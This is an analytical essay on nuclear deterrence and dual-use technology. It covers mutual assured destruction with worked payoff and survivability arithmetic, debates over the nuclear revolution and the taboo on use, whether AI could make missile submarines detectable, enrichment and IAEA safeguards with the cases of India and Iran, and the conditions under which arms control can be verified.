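In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok argues that other inventions could protect people instead. Cheap vaccines might defeat a home-made plague, and stronger buildings and scattered settlements might limit the damage from an easily made bomb. The vaccine example is more convincing than the buildings, and Bostrom's hypothetical is most troubling where no defence arrives in time. Tabarrok makes a stronger case that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. Governments have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history, and a government with no rivals would have strong reasons to crush dissent and keep the most dangerous weapons for itself.

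Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call this kind of danger "response risk", the chance that a measure against catastrophe does more harm than good. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, add that someone must decide what counts as a threat to humanity, and that a powerful group could easily present its own interests as everyone's. Neither argument shows that a society could survive easily made bombs without surveillance, and both choices may be unsafe.

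Policing could also make more people want to attack. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If surveillance doubled the number of would-be attackers, it would have to stop half of all attacks to keep the number of successful ones from rising. Bostrom's system is meant to stop nearly all attacks, so the effect matters most if the system works badly, as a real one might.

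Bostrom also supports narrower measures, such as keeping the bomb expensive. He would discourage research into laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could need less energy and a smaller plant. Tabarrok objects that companies making reactor fuel would obey a ban while North Korea ignored it. That is probably true, but North Korea would then have to develop the method without the companies' help.

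## How mutual assured destruction shapes relations between states

How a state can use nuclear weapons depends on its rivals' ability to retaliate. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had none. By the late 1960s the United States had thousands of far more powerful weapons, but it could not use them against the Soviet Union without expecting to lose its own cities.

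In this second situation, which strategists call mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two rivals can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The name began as a criticism. American officials spoke only of "assured destruction", and their critic Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute added "mutual" to make the acronym, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### From vulnerability to restraint

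Deterrence between such rivals works in four steps:

1. Neither side can protect its cities from the other's missiles.
2. Each side has enough well-protected or well-hidden weapons that some would survive a surprise attack. This is its second-strike capability.
3. Each side believes that the other would fire the surviving weapons in retaliation.
4. Each side therefore expects to lose far more than it could gain by attacking, and holds back.

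Two nuclear arsenals create mutual assured destruction only if each side can still retaliate after being attacked. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960, compared arsenals without this ability to a gunfight in the Old West. Either man could kill the other with a revolver, Schelling (1980) wrote, but whoever shot first had the advantage because the other might die before shooting back. If both men could count on living long enough to return fire with good aim, neither would gain much by drawing first.

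The third step depends on what people believe. McNamara (1967), then US secretary of defense, said in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* that the ability to destroy an attacker had to be both actual and credible. But a leader whose country had just lost its cities might see no point in killing millions more people, since retaliation could not bring the cities back. A British prime minister's letters of last resort may forbid retaliation, but an enemy cannot read them, so it would risk its own cities if it attacked on the assumption that they do.

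### When it pays to strike first

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, must each decide whether to strike or wait. The table gives illustrative scores for A and then for B, from 0 (no war) to −100 (destruction).

| A | B | Neither has second-strike capability | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Strikes | Waits | −10, −100 | −100, −100 |
| Waits | Strikes | −100, −10 | −100, −100 |
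| Strikes | Strikes | −60, −60 | −100, −100 |

Without second-strike capability, a surprise attack disarms the victim and costs the attacker little. A's best choice then depends on what it expects B to do. If B is certain to wait, A should wait too, since 0 is better than −10. If B is certain to strike, A should strike as well, since −60 is better than −100. If p is the probability that B strikes, A can expect:

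- from waiting: −100p
- from striking: −10(1 − p) − 60p = −10 − 50p

Striking is better for A whenever p, the chance it assigns to B attacking, is above 0.2, even if A wants nothing from B. B has the same payoffs, so if it learns that a false alarm has made A nervous, it has a reason to strike before A does. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling tried to work out whether two fully rational players could end up at war this way, because each fears that the other is afraid.

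If both states have second-strike capability, A loses 100 by striking, whatever B was planning, but by waiting it loses 100 only if B attacks. Waiting is therefore better unless an attack is certain, in which case the two choices are equally bad. This makes a false alarm less dangerous, because A can wait to find out whether a warning is real.

Second-strike capability also restrains a state that wants to conquer its rival. Suppose A would gain 10 from a successful surprise attack instead of losing 10. Without second-strike capability, striking is A's best choice whatever B does. With it, A would strike only if it thought B very unlikely to retaliate. If B would wait unless attacked, and would retaliate against an attack with probability q, A expects 10(1 − q) − 100q from striking, which is negative once q is above about 9 per cent. A threat of retaliation can therefore deter an enemy even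 if it suspects a bluff.

Schelling called a missile that can destroy cities but cannot hit the enemy's missiles "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by firing first. He thought an accurate missile aimed at enemy silos was more dangerous to peace, although it might kill fewer people. He also thought the United States should want Soviet missile submarines to be safe, since a government that trusts its submarines has less reason to panic.

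### How many warheads have to survive

Whether a state has a second-strike capability is partly a matter of arithmetic:

warheads that land = warheads owned × share that survive the first strike × share of survivors that arrive

Suppose that 10 per cent of a state's warheads survive and 80 per cent of those reach their targets. A large and a small arsenal then give very different results:

- 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 80
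- 50 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 4

McNamara's department had to decide how many warheads would be enough. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the strategy of the period, officials settled on the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Their analysts estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Doubling the warheads to 200 would raise those shares to only 21 and 72 per cent.

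By this standard, the 80 warheads in the example are too few. They might destroy about half of Soviet industry but would kill roughly 30 million people, well short of a fifth of the population. A quarter of the 1,000 warheads, rather than a tenth, would have to survive for 200 to land.

McNamara set the standard for political as much as military reasons. He had earlier asked for the ability to destroy 25 to 30 per cent of the Soviet population and two-thirds of Soviet industry, as Arms Control Wonk (2011) recounts. He bought 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although the Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. The same article quotes McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, who explained that McNamara chose 1,000 because Congress would find it acceptably large, and that he could not show that strategy required it.

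Leitenberg (2026) notes that big cities cannot move, so planners can estimate fairly easily how many warheads it would take to destroy a given share of them. In his 1967 speech, McNamara estimated that 400 warheads would destroy a third of the Soviet population and half its industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 at the time. If 80 per cent of the warheads that survived a Soviet first strike reached their targets, 500 would have to survive, or a little under a quarter of those on alert.

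Four warheads fall far below any of these standards, but they could still kill well over a million people. Bundy wrote in 1969 that leaders would recognise a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities as a catastrophic blunder. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school of thought that agrees with him and holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because the attacker cannot be sure of destroying all of it. Deterrence without assured destruction is probably less reliable in a crisis, when a frightened government might gamble that none of its opponent's weapons will survive an attack.

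A larger arsenal also tends to be harder to destroy. Schelling imagined an attacker whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, and a defender who needs 100 left over to retaliate. If the attacker fires everything at once, it needs:

- just over 200 missiles against 200
- more than 800 against 400
- more than 2,400 against 800

The attacker therefore needs as many missiles as the defender in the smallest case and three times as many in the largest. Schelling concluded that an arms race does not necessarily make war more likely, and that partial disarmament does not necessarily make it less likely. He admitted that the calculation was too simple to justify arms races in general. It also assumes one warhead per missile. In the 1970s both superpowers began putting several warheads on each missile. With three warheads per missile, an attacker with 800 missiles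 has the 2,400 warheads it needs against 800 enemy missiles.

### Before the second arsenal

At the same survival and arrival rates, a state with a single bomb would have only an 8 per cent chance of hitting its target after a surprise attack, so the bomb would be useful mainly for striking first or against an enemy without nuclear weapons.

From 1945 to 1949, the United States could use nuclear weapons without facing nuclear retaliation. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* describes the attack on Hiroshima as a threat to all of Japan, aimed more at the survivors in Tokyo than at Hiroshima's factories. The United States used the bomb when only a few existed and Japan could not respond in kind, which suggests that the bomb alone does not make governments hold back.

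Even as the only country with nuclear weapons, the United States could not dictate to the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when the United States had about 50 atomic bombs. The first Soviet test, in 1949, did not yet create mutual assured destruction. The Soviet Union still needed many more bombs, a dependable way to deliver them to American cities, and confidence that some would survive an attack, which took another decade or more.

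The idea of mutual deterrence is older than nuclear weapons. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in 1934 that if two powers could do each other equally terrible damage by some method of war, probably neither would use it. He was talking about bombing from the air, but within a few years Britain and Germany were bombing each other's cities. Schelling's explanation is that aircraft with ordinary explosives could not hurt a country badly enough, or at least not quickly enough, to decide a war without defeating its armed forces.

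He also doubted that nuclear weapons were the first to let people exterminate a nation. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and he thought the United States could have killed most of its population with bombing, blockade and disease. Against defenceless people, he wrote, nuclear weapons can do little "that cannot be done with an ice pick". But killing that many people by hand would take years, and the killers would first have to defeat the enemy's army. Nuclear missiles can do it in hours without defeating the army first.

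Knives produce nothing like MAD. Two neighbours with knives can each kill the other, but a locked door is a fairly good defence, and a dead neighbour cannot retaliate. Armies with swords had to defeat the enemy's army before they could massacre its population, so the losing side could seldom destroy the winner. Rulers who distrusted each other sometimes exchanged hostages to guarantee a promise. Schelling saw the nuclear balance as a modern version of this practice, in which each government holds the other's entire population hostage without moving anyone.

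### The nuclear revolution and its critics

Some scholars concluded that this situation had permanently changed world politics. The strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. Robert Jervis based his version of the argument on the claim that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war. Green (2020) quotes this claim in *The Revolution that Failed* as the root of the theory. Kenneth Waltz went further in 1981, arguing that the slow spread of nuclear weapons could make war less likely because the weapons make governments of any ideology cautious.

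If Waltz is right, the bomb comes close to being inherently political in its effect on relations between states, as well as in the kind of command it requires.

Green, a political scientist, sets out how mutual assured destruction ought to change relations between states. Once both sides can retaliate, neither can become meaningfully stronger, so extra weapons are useless and arms races should end. Arms control should be easy, because neither side has much to lose from it. Governments should also stop challenging the status quo, since the side defending it usually cares more and will take greater risks.

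During the Cold War, however, the United States spent heavily on counterforce weapons, which were accurate enough to destroy the other side's nuclear forces, even after mutual vulnerability was well established. It repeatedly considered missile defences and shelters for its population, and it planned for a long nuclear war that it might in some sense win. In Green's judgment, years of arms talks in the 1970s produced little more than limits at very high numbers. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) follows American nuclear policy from 1948 to 1991 and sums it up as a continuous search for superiority.

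Part of Green's explanation is that the stalemate was less secure than it appeared. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press write in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that at times during the Cold War, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. In an earlier article, Lieber and Press (2016) had argued that MAD may describe only some pairs of nuclear states. A government that thinks it or its rival might escape mutual vulnerability has a sensible reason to keep competing.

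Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, accuses Green of attacking a straw man. In Perkovich's reading, Jervis and the others held that nuclear competition *should* fade once both sides can retaliate, not that it would. They never expected rivalry to stop everywhere, and Jervis predicted that the remaining crises would mostly start in peripheral regions, through the actions of local governments. Perkovich blames much of the arms race on people with narrower interests, such as weapons laboratories. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos, used to tell his Russian counterparts that his laboratory's real enemy had been the other American weapons laboratory, Livermore, and they would say the same about their own rival laboratory.

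Perkovich also questions what the competition achieved. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces around the world on alert, hoping to scare Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions. Perkovich says the alert had no effect on Soviet leaders. One failed bluff does not prove that nuclear superiority is useless, but Green's case would be stronger if he could point to a crisis in which superiority changed the outcome.

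If the theory only describes what leaders ought to do, as this defence holds, then an arms race cannot refute it, but the theory also cannot explain why leaders pursued one. It is left with the narrower prediction that states will not deliberately start a major war against a rival that can retaliate. The record fits that prediction, although Green notes that the long peace has other possible explanations, including economic interdependence and the division of the world between two great powers.

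Green counts two conventional wars between nuclear-armed states, and India and Pakistan fought again for four days in May 2025. Schelling had written that limited wars may become less inhibited when neither side fears an all-out surprise attack. MAD has therefore been much better at limiting how far wars between nuclear states escalate than at stopping those states from competing or fighting at all.

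### Why some arsenals frighten nobody

Britain could destroy dozens of American cities, and its submarines would be very hard to find. Judged only by the warheads that would survive a first strike, Britain and the United States are in much the same position as two enemies. Yet American officials do not worry about a British attack. Wendt (1995), in *Constructing International Politics*, observed that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not.

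In the payoff table, friendship is a very low p, the chance that the other state will strike. If p is close to zero, neither state has a reason to attack even when both arsenals are vulnerable, so two friendly states don't need MAD to keep the peace. The table doesn't explain where p comes from. Wendt argues that governments learn what to expect of each other from how they act, so arming makes others fearful, while reassurance can build trust, as Soviet policy did in the late 1980s.

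Mutual assured destruction (MAD) requires hostility between states as well as weapons, and that hostility is not part of a weapon's design. Wendt points out that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones. But he goes too far when he writes that material capabilities "as such explain nothing". Five North Korean warheads worry Americans much more than five North Korean rifles would, although the hostility is the same.

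### The taboo on use

MAD also cannot explain why nuclear states have refrained from using nuclear weapons against countries that had none. The United States lost a war in Vietnam without using them, and the Soviet Union did the same in Afghanistan.

In the 1950s many American officials expected the use of nuclear weapons to become accepted. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, quotes Admiral Arthur Radford, then the country's most senior military officer, who predicted in 1956 that people everywhere would accept the use of these weapons as soon as they could get them. She argues that a nuclear taboo developed instead. By this she means a widely held belief that using the weapons first is wrong, not just the fact that nobody has used them since 1945.

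Her history describes a political dispute over whether nuclear weapons are neutral tools. One side held the traditional military view that technology is value-neutral, so firing a small nuclear shell at a warship would be no worse than firing any other shell. The other side, which largely won, wanted to rule out nuclear weapons themselves, whatever their size or target.

Moral questions aside, Schelling thought a total ban on using nuclear weapons had the advantage that both sides could recognise "none" without negotiating. Any other limit would be arbitrary because the weapons come in so many sizes. He wrote that nobody bans bows and arrows on the grounds that they kill people, because there is a tradition of using them. The tradition of not using nuclear weapons constrains governments because each expects the others to observe it.

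Tannenwald accepts part of this but denies that the line was obvious. She argues that anti-nuclear campaigners, the United Nations and states without the bomb had to draw it, against long resistance from the American government, which wanted to keep the option of using the weapons. She also finds that the taboo began to form before the superpowers reached their stalemate in the 1960s, so MAD alone cannot explain it. If she is right, the restraint owes a good deal to people and states without nuclear weapons.

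The strength of the nuclear taboo is uncertain. Stacie Goddard and Colleen Larkin note in *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) that Eisenhower's government seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War, and that advisers gave Kennedy a plan for the 1961 Berlin crisis whose last phase was general nuclear war. Wikipedia's *Nuclear taboo* describes surveys in several countries in which most people endorsed a nuclear strike if it was the most effective option, but fewer did if it would kill many civilians. They seem to object more to killing civilians than to nuclear weapons themselves. But people answering a survey aren't responsible for the consequences of a strike, and a president might feel the prohibition more strongly. Charli Carpenter is more hopeful in *Why the Nuclear Taboo Is Stronger Than Ever* (2025).

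### Could AI expose the hidden weapons?

Missile silos no longer offer much protection against an accurate attacker. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently, the expected number of surviving silos is:

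- 1985: 200 × 0.91² ≈ 166
- today: 200 × 0.10² = 2

Nuclear states therefore depend increasingly on hiding their weapons in submarines and on trucks that move around. AI could make these weapons easier to find. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy discussed three ways a state might take away a rival's second strike. It could find and destroy all the weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to stop any surviving missiles.

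*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers the first of these through a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The United States is planning twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines. In the scenario, before the last of them first goes to sea, the science of finding submarines is already fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The scenario is not a forecast, and the paper stresses how uncertain the pace of such research is. But it cites real work on using AI to pick out the faint magnetic disturbance of a steel hull and to combine signals from different kinds of sensor.

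Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, focuses more on manufacturing. In the version the Foundation for American Innovation published in June, he argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford enough sensors, missiles and interceptors to make a disarming strike realistic, while its rival struggled to pay for countermeasures. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a nuclear arsenal gives only temporary protection to a state that falls behind in AI.

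Others expect much less. In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez examined the technologies usually mentioned in this debate and found that only one, using AI to process sound from underwater microphones, would improve submarine detection, and only gradually. He considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also doubt that AI will end deterrence. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* summarises their case that the ocean is vast and noisy, and that the state hiding its weapons can use new technology too. Physicists made a similar objection to Lieber and Press in a 2018 letter on the American Physical Society's website, complaining that the pair had not compared progress in hiding weapons with progress in finding them.

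These forecasts differ partly because they rest on different assumptions. Sanchez looked at known detection methods, while Pruet and colleagues asked what would happen if AI brought forward methods that nobody expects for decades. Sanchez's findings are good evidence about the next generation of sonar but weaker evidence about a world in which research runs ten times faster. Pimpale's argument also depends on the leader keeping its advantage in AI long enough to build everything before its rival reacts.

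An attacker would also need an almost perfect success rate. Suppose a state has eight missile submarines at sea, and its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of sinking all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. A single surviving American submarine can carry around 90 warheads, though they are smaller than the one-megaton weapons in McNamara's calculations. But the attempts might not be independent, because a sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same design, so a breakthrough could expose the whole fleet at once.

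Fear of such a breakthrough could be dangerous even if the breakthrough never comes. A government that expected to lose its second-strike capability might build more weapons, keep them ready to fire at shorter notice, or give commanders advance permission to launch. Each of these would make an accidental or mistaken war more likely. The United States and Russia are also freer to add weapons because New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 (Kimball, 2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*).

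During the Cold War, Schelling thought the United States had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines in case the Soviet Union found one first, but he hoped neither country would succeed. He warned that nature might have "planted mischievous secrets" that would let both sides destroy weapons faster than they could learn to protect them. If AI uncovers such a secret, mutual assured destruction could end even though states still have nuclear weapons.

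## When civil and military uses share the same material

Nuclear weapons require fissile material, and a country can do much of the work of making it in plants that also serve power stations. Governments that want to stop nuclear weapons from spreading therefore have to monitor fuel plants and reactors as well as missile bases.

### What "dual-use" means

In the older sense, a technology is dual-use if it has both civil and military applications. Many people now use the term more loosely, for anything that can do both good and harm. Technologies often fit the looser sense but not the older one. A tank has almost no civil use, but an army can use it to defend a city or to shell one. A laboratory that studies a dangerous virus may have no military connection, but it could cause a disaster if the virus escaped.

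In arms control, "dual-use" mostly refers to things with both civil and military uses, but these vary widely. A cook can turn a kitchen knife into a weapon in a second, without altering it or telling anyone. An enrichment plant can serve a power programme or a weapons programme, but switching to weapons takes further enrichment, many employees and a separate organisation to build the warheads. Outsiders may still miss the switch, because the plant can look the same in satellite images throughout. Export rules also apply the term to goods with a huge range of uses, such as machine tools and advanced AI chips.

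The science writer Philip Ball objects to the term "dual use" in The New World's *The dangerous myth of ‘neutral’ technology*. He argues that it implies technology is neutral, "as if the choice is up to us". Many technologies, such as mobile phones, bring a mix of benefits and drawbacks with them, he says. His main criticism is of governments that buy software from companies such as Palantir as though the owners' political aims had no bearing on the product.

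Ball's complaint fits the looser sense well. A minister who calls a surveillance system dual-use may be suggesting that only its abuse needs attention. But nuclear officials use the word as a reason for control. When they call an enrichment plant dual-use, they mean that somebody should check how it is used instead of relying on the owner's stated purpose. They can also accept that the plant affects relations between states even while it makes only reactor fuel, because neighbouring states know it could make material for weapons.

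### Why enrichment worries inspectors

Most power reactors run on uranium that is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while bombs use about 90 per cent. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because enrichment works by removing the other atoms, nearly all of them uranium-238, and most of those must be removed just to reach reactor level. The table follows 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, assuming for simplicity that the plant loses none of the uranium-235.

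| Stage | Atoms left | Uranium-235 among them | Other atoms removed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 1,000 | 7 | 0 |
| Reactor fuel (4%) | 175 | 7 | 825 |
| 20% | 35 | 7 | 965 |
| About 90% | 8 | 7 | 992 |

By this count, reactor fuel is already 825/992, or 83 per cent, of the way to weapons grade. Published estimates are usually lower, at roughly 70 per cent, because real plants lose some uranium-235 and the effort depends on more than the number of atoms removed. By the time uranium is enriched to 20 per cent uranium-235, the plant has done about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

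Plutonium creates a similar overlap. It forms in the fuel of ordinary uranium reactors as they run, and a chemical process called reprocessing separates it from the used fuel. Reprocessing has a civil purpose too, because reactors can use the plutonium as new fuel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that countries don't divert material from civil programmes to weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. For high enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and for low enriched uranium an amount containing 75 kilograms. The agency also estimates how long a fully prepared state would need to turn each material into metal parts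 for a bomb. The estimates range from 7–10 days for high enriched uranium metal to 3–12 months for low enriched uranium, and they help determine how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion.

These figures are conventions for planning inspections. The agency says they allow for losses in manufacturing and are not critical masses, and critics have argued that they are too high. Inspection rules cannot change the underlying physics, so they cannot make reactor fuel harder to enrich further.

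### India and Iran

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, on the condition that India would use it only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied heavy water for it. India separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel in its own plant and used the plutonium in an underground explosion in the Rajasthan desert in May 1974.

The Indian government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion. The description had some plausibility, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosives for digging and mining. But Raja Ramanna, who had directed the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. Canada had accepted a promise about India's intentions without a reliable way to enforce it. After the explosion, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and seven supplier countries, including both superpowers, formed what became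 the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would export and to whom.

India did not need a large power industry to carry out its 1974 nuclear test, and most nuclear states made their first bomb material in plants built for that purpose. The test is therefore better evidence about research reactors and reprocessing than about power stations.

Iran's enrichment programme has been harder to judge. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr, so critics ask why Iran needs to enrich uranium. Iranian governments answer that foreign suppliers have let them down before and that they have a right to make their own fuel. A 2015 agreement kept Iranian enrichment below 4 per cent, under close inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above what an ordinary power station uses.

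EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate of the most enriched stock, which was 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. At 60 per cent, that comes to:

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Iran would have needed to enrich its uranium stock only a little further to get weapons-grade material. The size of the stock does not prove that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that it was not building one.

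Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants. Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. In November 2026 the IAEA told its board that it had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The agency also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June. Inspectors had planned to visit that plant on the day the bombing started, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

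Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that a wider war began on 28 February 2026 and nuclear facilities came under attack again. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June, but talks on the nuclear programme missed their August deadline, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Iran's foreign minister said on 5 December that negotiations could still resume. But the secretary of Iran's security council has ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad under any deal with the United States, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports.

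The overlap between civil and military uses let Iran explain its plants as civil and gave Israel and the United States a reason to bomb them. The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium but left outsiders knowing much less about the uranium it already had.

### From a physical fact to a political bargain

American officials had foreseen this sort of trouble in 1946. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a group of consultants, led by David Lilienthal, how the world could control atomic energy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of their thinking. The Acheson-Lilienthal report described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Its argument went roughly like this:

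1. Countries will want atomic energy for peaceful purposes.
2. The plants they build for it will take them much of the way to a bomb.
3. If rival nations own these plants, inspectors will have to work out what the owners intend, and the owners will have many chances to deceive them.
4. An international authority should therefore own the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself, leaving only the safer work to nations.

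International ownership would also make cheating easier to recognise. A government could argue with inspectors for months about the purpose of a national plant, but seizing an international one would alarm everyone at once. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

Physics supports the second step but does not by itself lead to the fourth. Countries could have given up atomic energy, or relied on inspection and accepted the risk. The consultants chose international ownership because they wanted the benefits of atomic energy and did not trust national rivals to share them safely.

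The plan failed within months. The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the American version to the United Nations, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. The Soviet government also expected other countries to outvote it on the new authority, and it was already working on its own bomb.

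The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, left the plants in national hands and so accepted the danger that the Acheson-Lilienthal group had wanted to remove. It recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, these members kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member may therefore build an enrichment plant if it uses the plant peacefully and lets inspectors in.

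The non-proliferation regime also treats countries unequally. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards at selected facilities under voluntary agreements that let them withdraw material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials. France may keep nuclear weapons while Brazil may not acquire them because France had tested one before the cut-off date the treaty's negotiators chose, not because of any property of uranium.

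In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and American promises to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany probably helped limit the number.

### What counts as nuclear

The historian Gabrielle Hecht argues that politics also decides which places and materials count as nuclear. She calls this status "nuclearity" in *Being Nuclear* (2012), her study of uranium mining in Africa. Niger, Gabon and Namibia had exported uranium for years when a US government report in 1995 left all three off its list of countries with nuclear activities. Yet uranium seemed to be enough to make Iraq nuclear in 2003, when President George W. Bush cited an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy it in Africa as evidence of a weapons programme.

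Definitions like these affect who gets attention and protection. The agreements quoted in the IAEA's glossary exclude ore and ore residue from the "source material" under safeguards, although every bomb programme starts with ore. Hecht argues that because few people thought of African mines as nuclear workplaces, companies and governments often did little to measure or limit the miners' exposure to radiation.

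Hecht's earlier book, *The Radiance of France* (1998), describes officials who used the overlap deliberately. In the 1950s, France's atomic energy commission developed reactors that could make both electricity and plutonium suitable for weapons, before the government had openly committed itself to building a bomb. By the time it did, much of the work was already under way. Hecht's history suggests that reactor design mattered more than Winner allowed, since the French engineers could have chosen a reactor less suited to making bomb material. Winner thought supporters of nuclear power were "dead wrong" to believe that better design could fix its social effects.

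Her argument applies to how governments classify things as nuclear, such as whether a miner counts as a nuclear worker, but not to the physics that determines whether plutonium will explode.

### When arms control can work

Governments have agreed to inspections of nuclear plants but never of drones or satellites, which are also dual-use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civil ones. Integration is how widely it has spread through the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to see more to catch cheating. If the technology is widespread, whatever they see may reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

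Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few, specialised uses | Uses throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Agreements face few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreements rely on each side's own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
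| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements are possible with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970. Agreements almost always fail. |

Military missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart between 1964 and the early 1970s. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its missile force. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles were in underground silos, while rockets for space exploration stood on large launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit ballistic missiles.

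Satellites became harder to judge over the same period, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Satellites had also become important to ordinary military operations and to business. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. During the first round, the Soviets kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections to verify a ban could reveal too much about other American space systems.

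This comparison is Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence, because the same two governments were negotiating over both technologies in the same years. The governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while the satellite talks were stuck. The other evidence is less conclusive, because Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves, only two cases fall in the most favourable group, and several others neither clearly support nor contradict the theory. The Biological Weapons Convention exists even though biotechnology is in the least favourable group. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the convention supports their theory, because nobody found an adequate way to verify it.

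It is hard to tell whether a nuclear plant serves civil or military purposes, but nuclear plants are somewhat separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors who visit them learn little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not mention wider military risks. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

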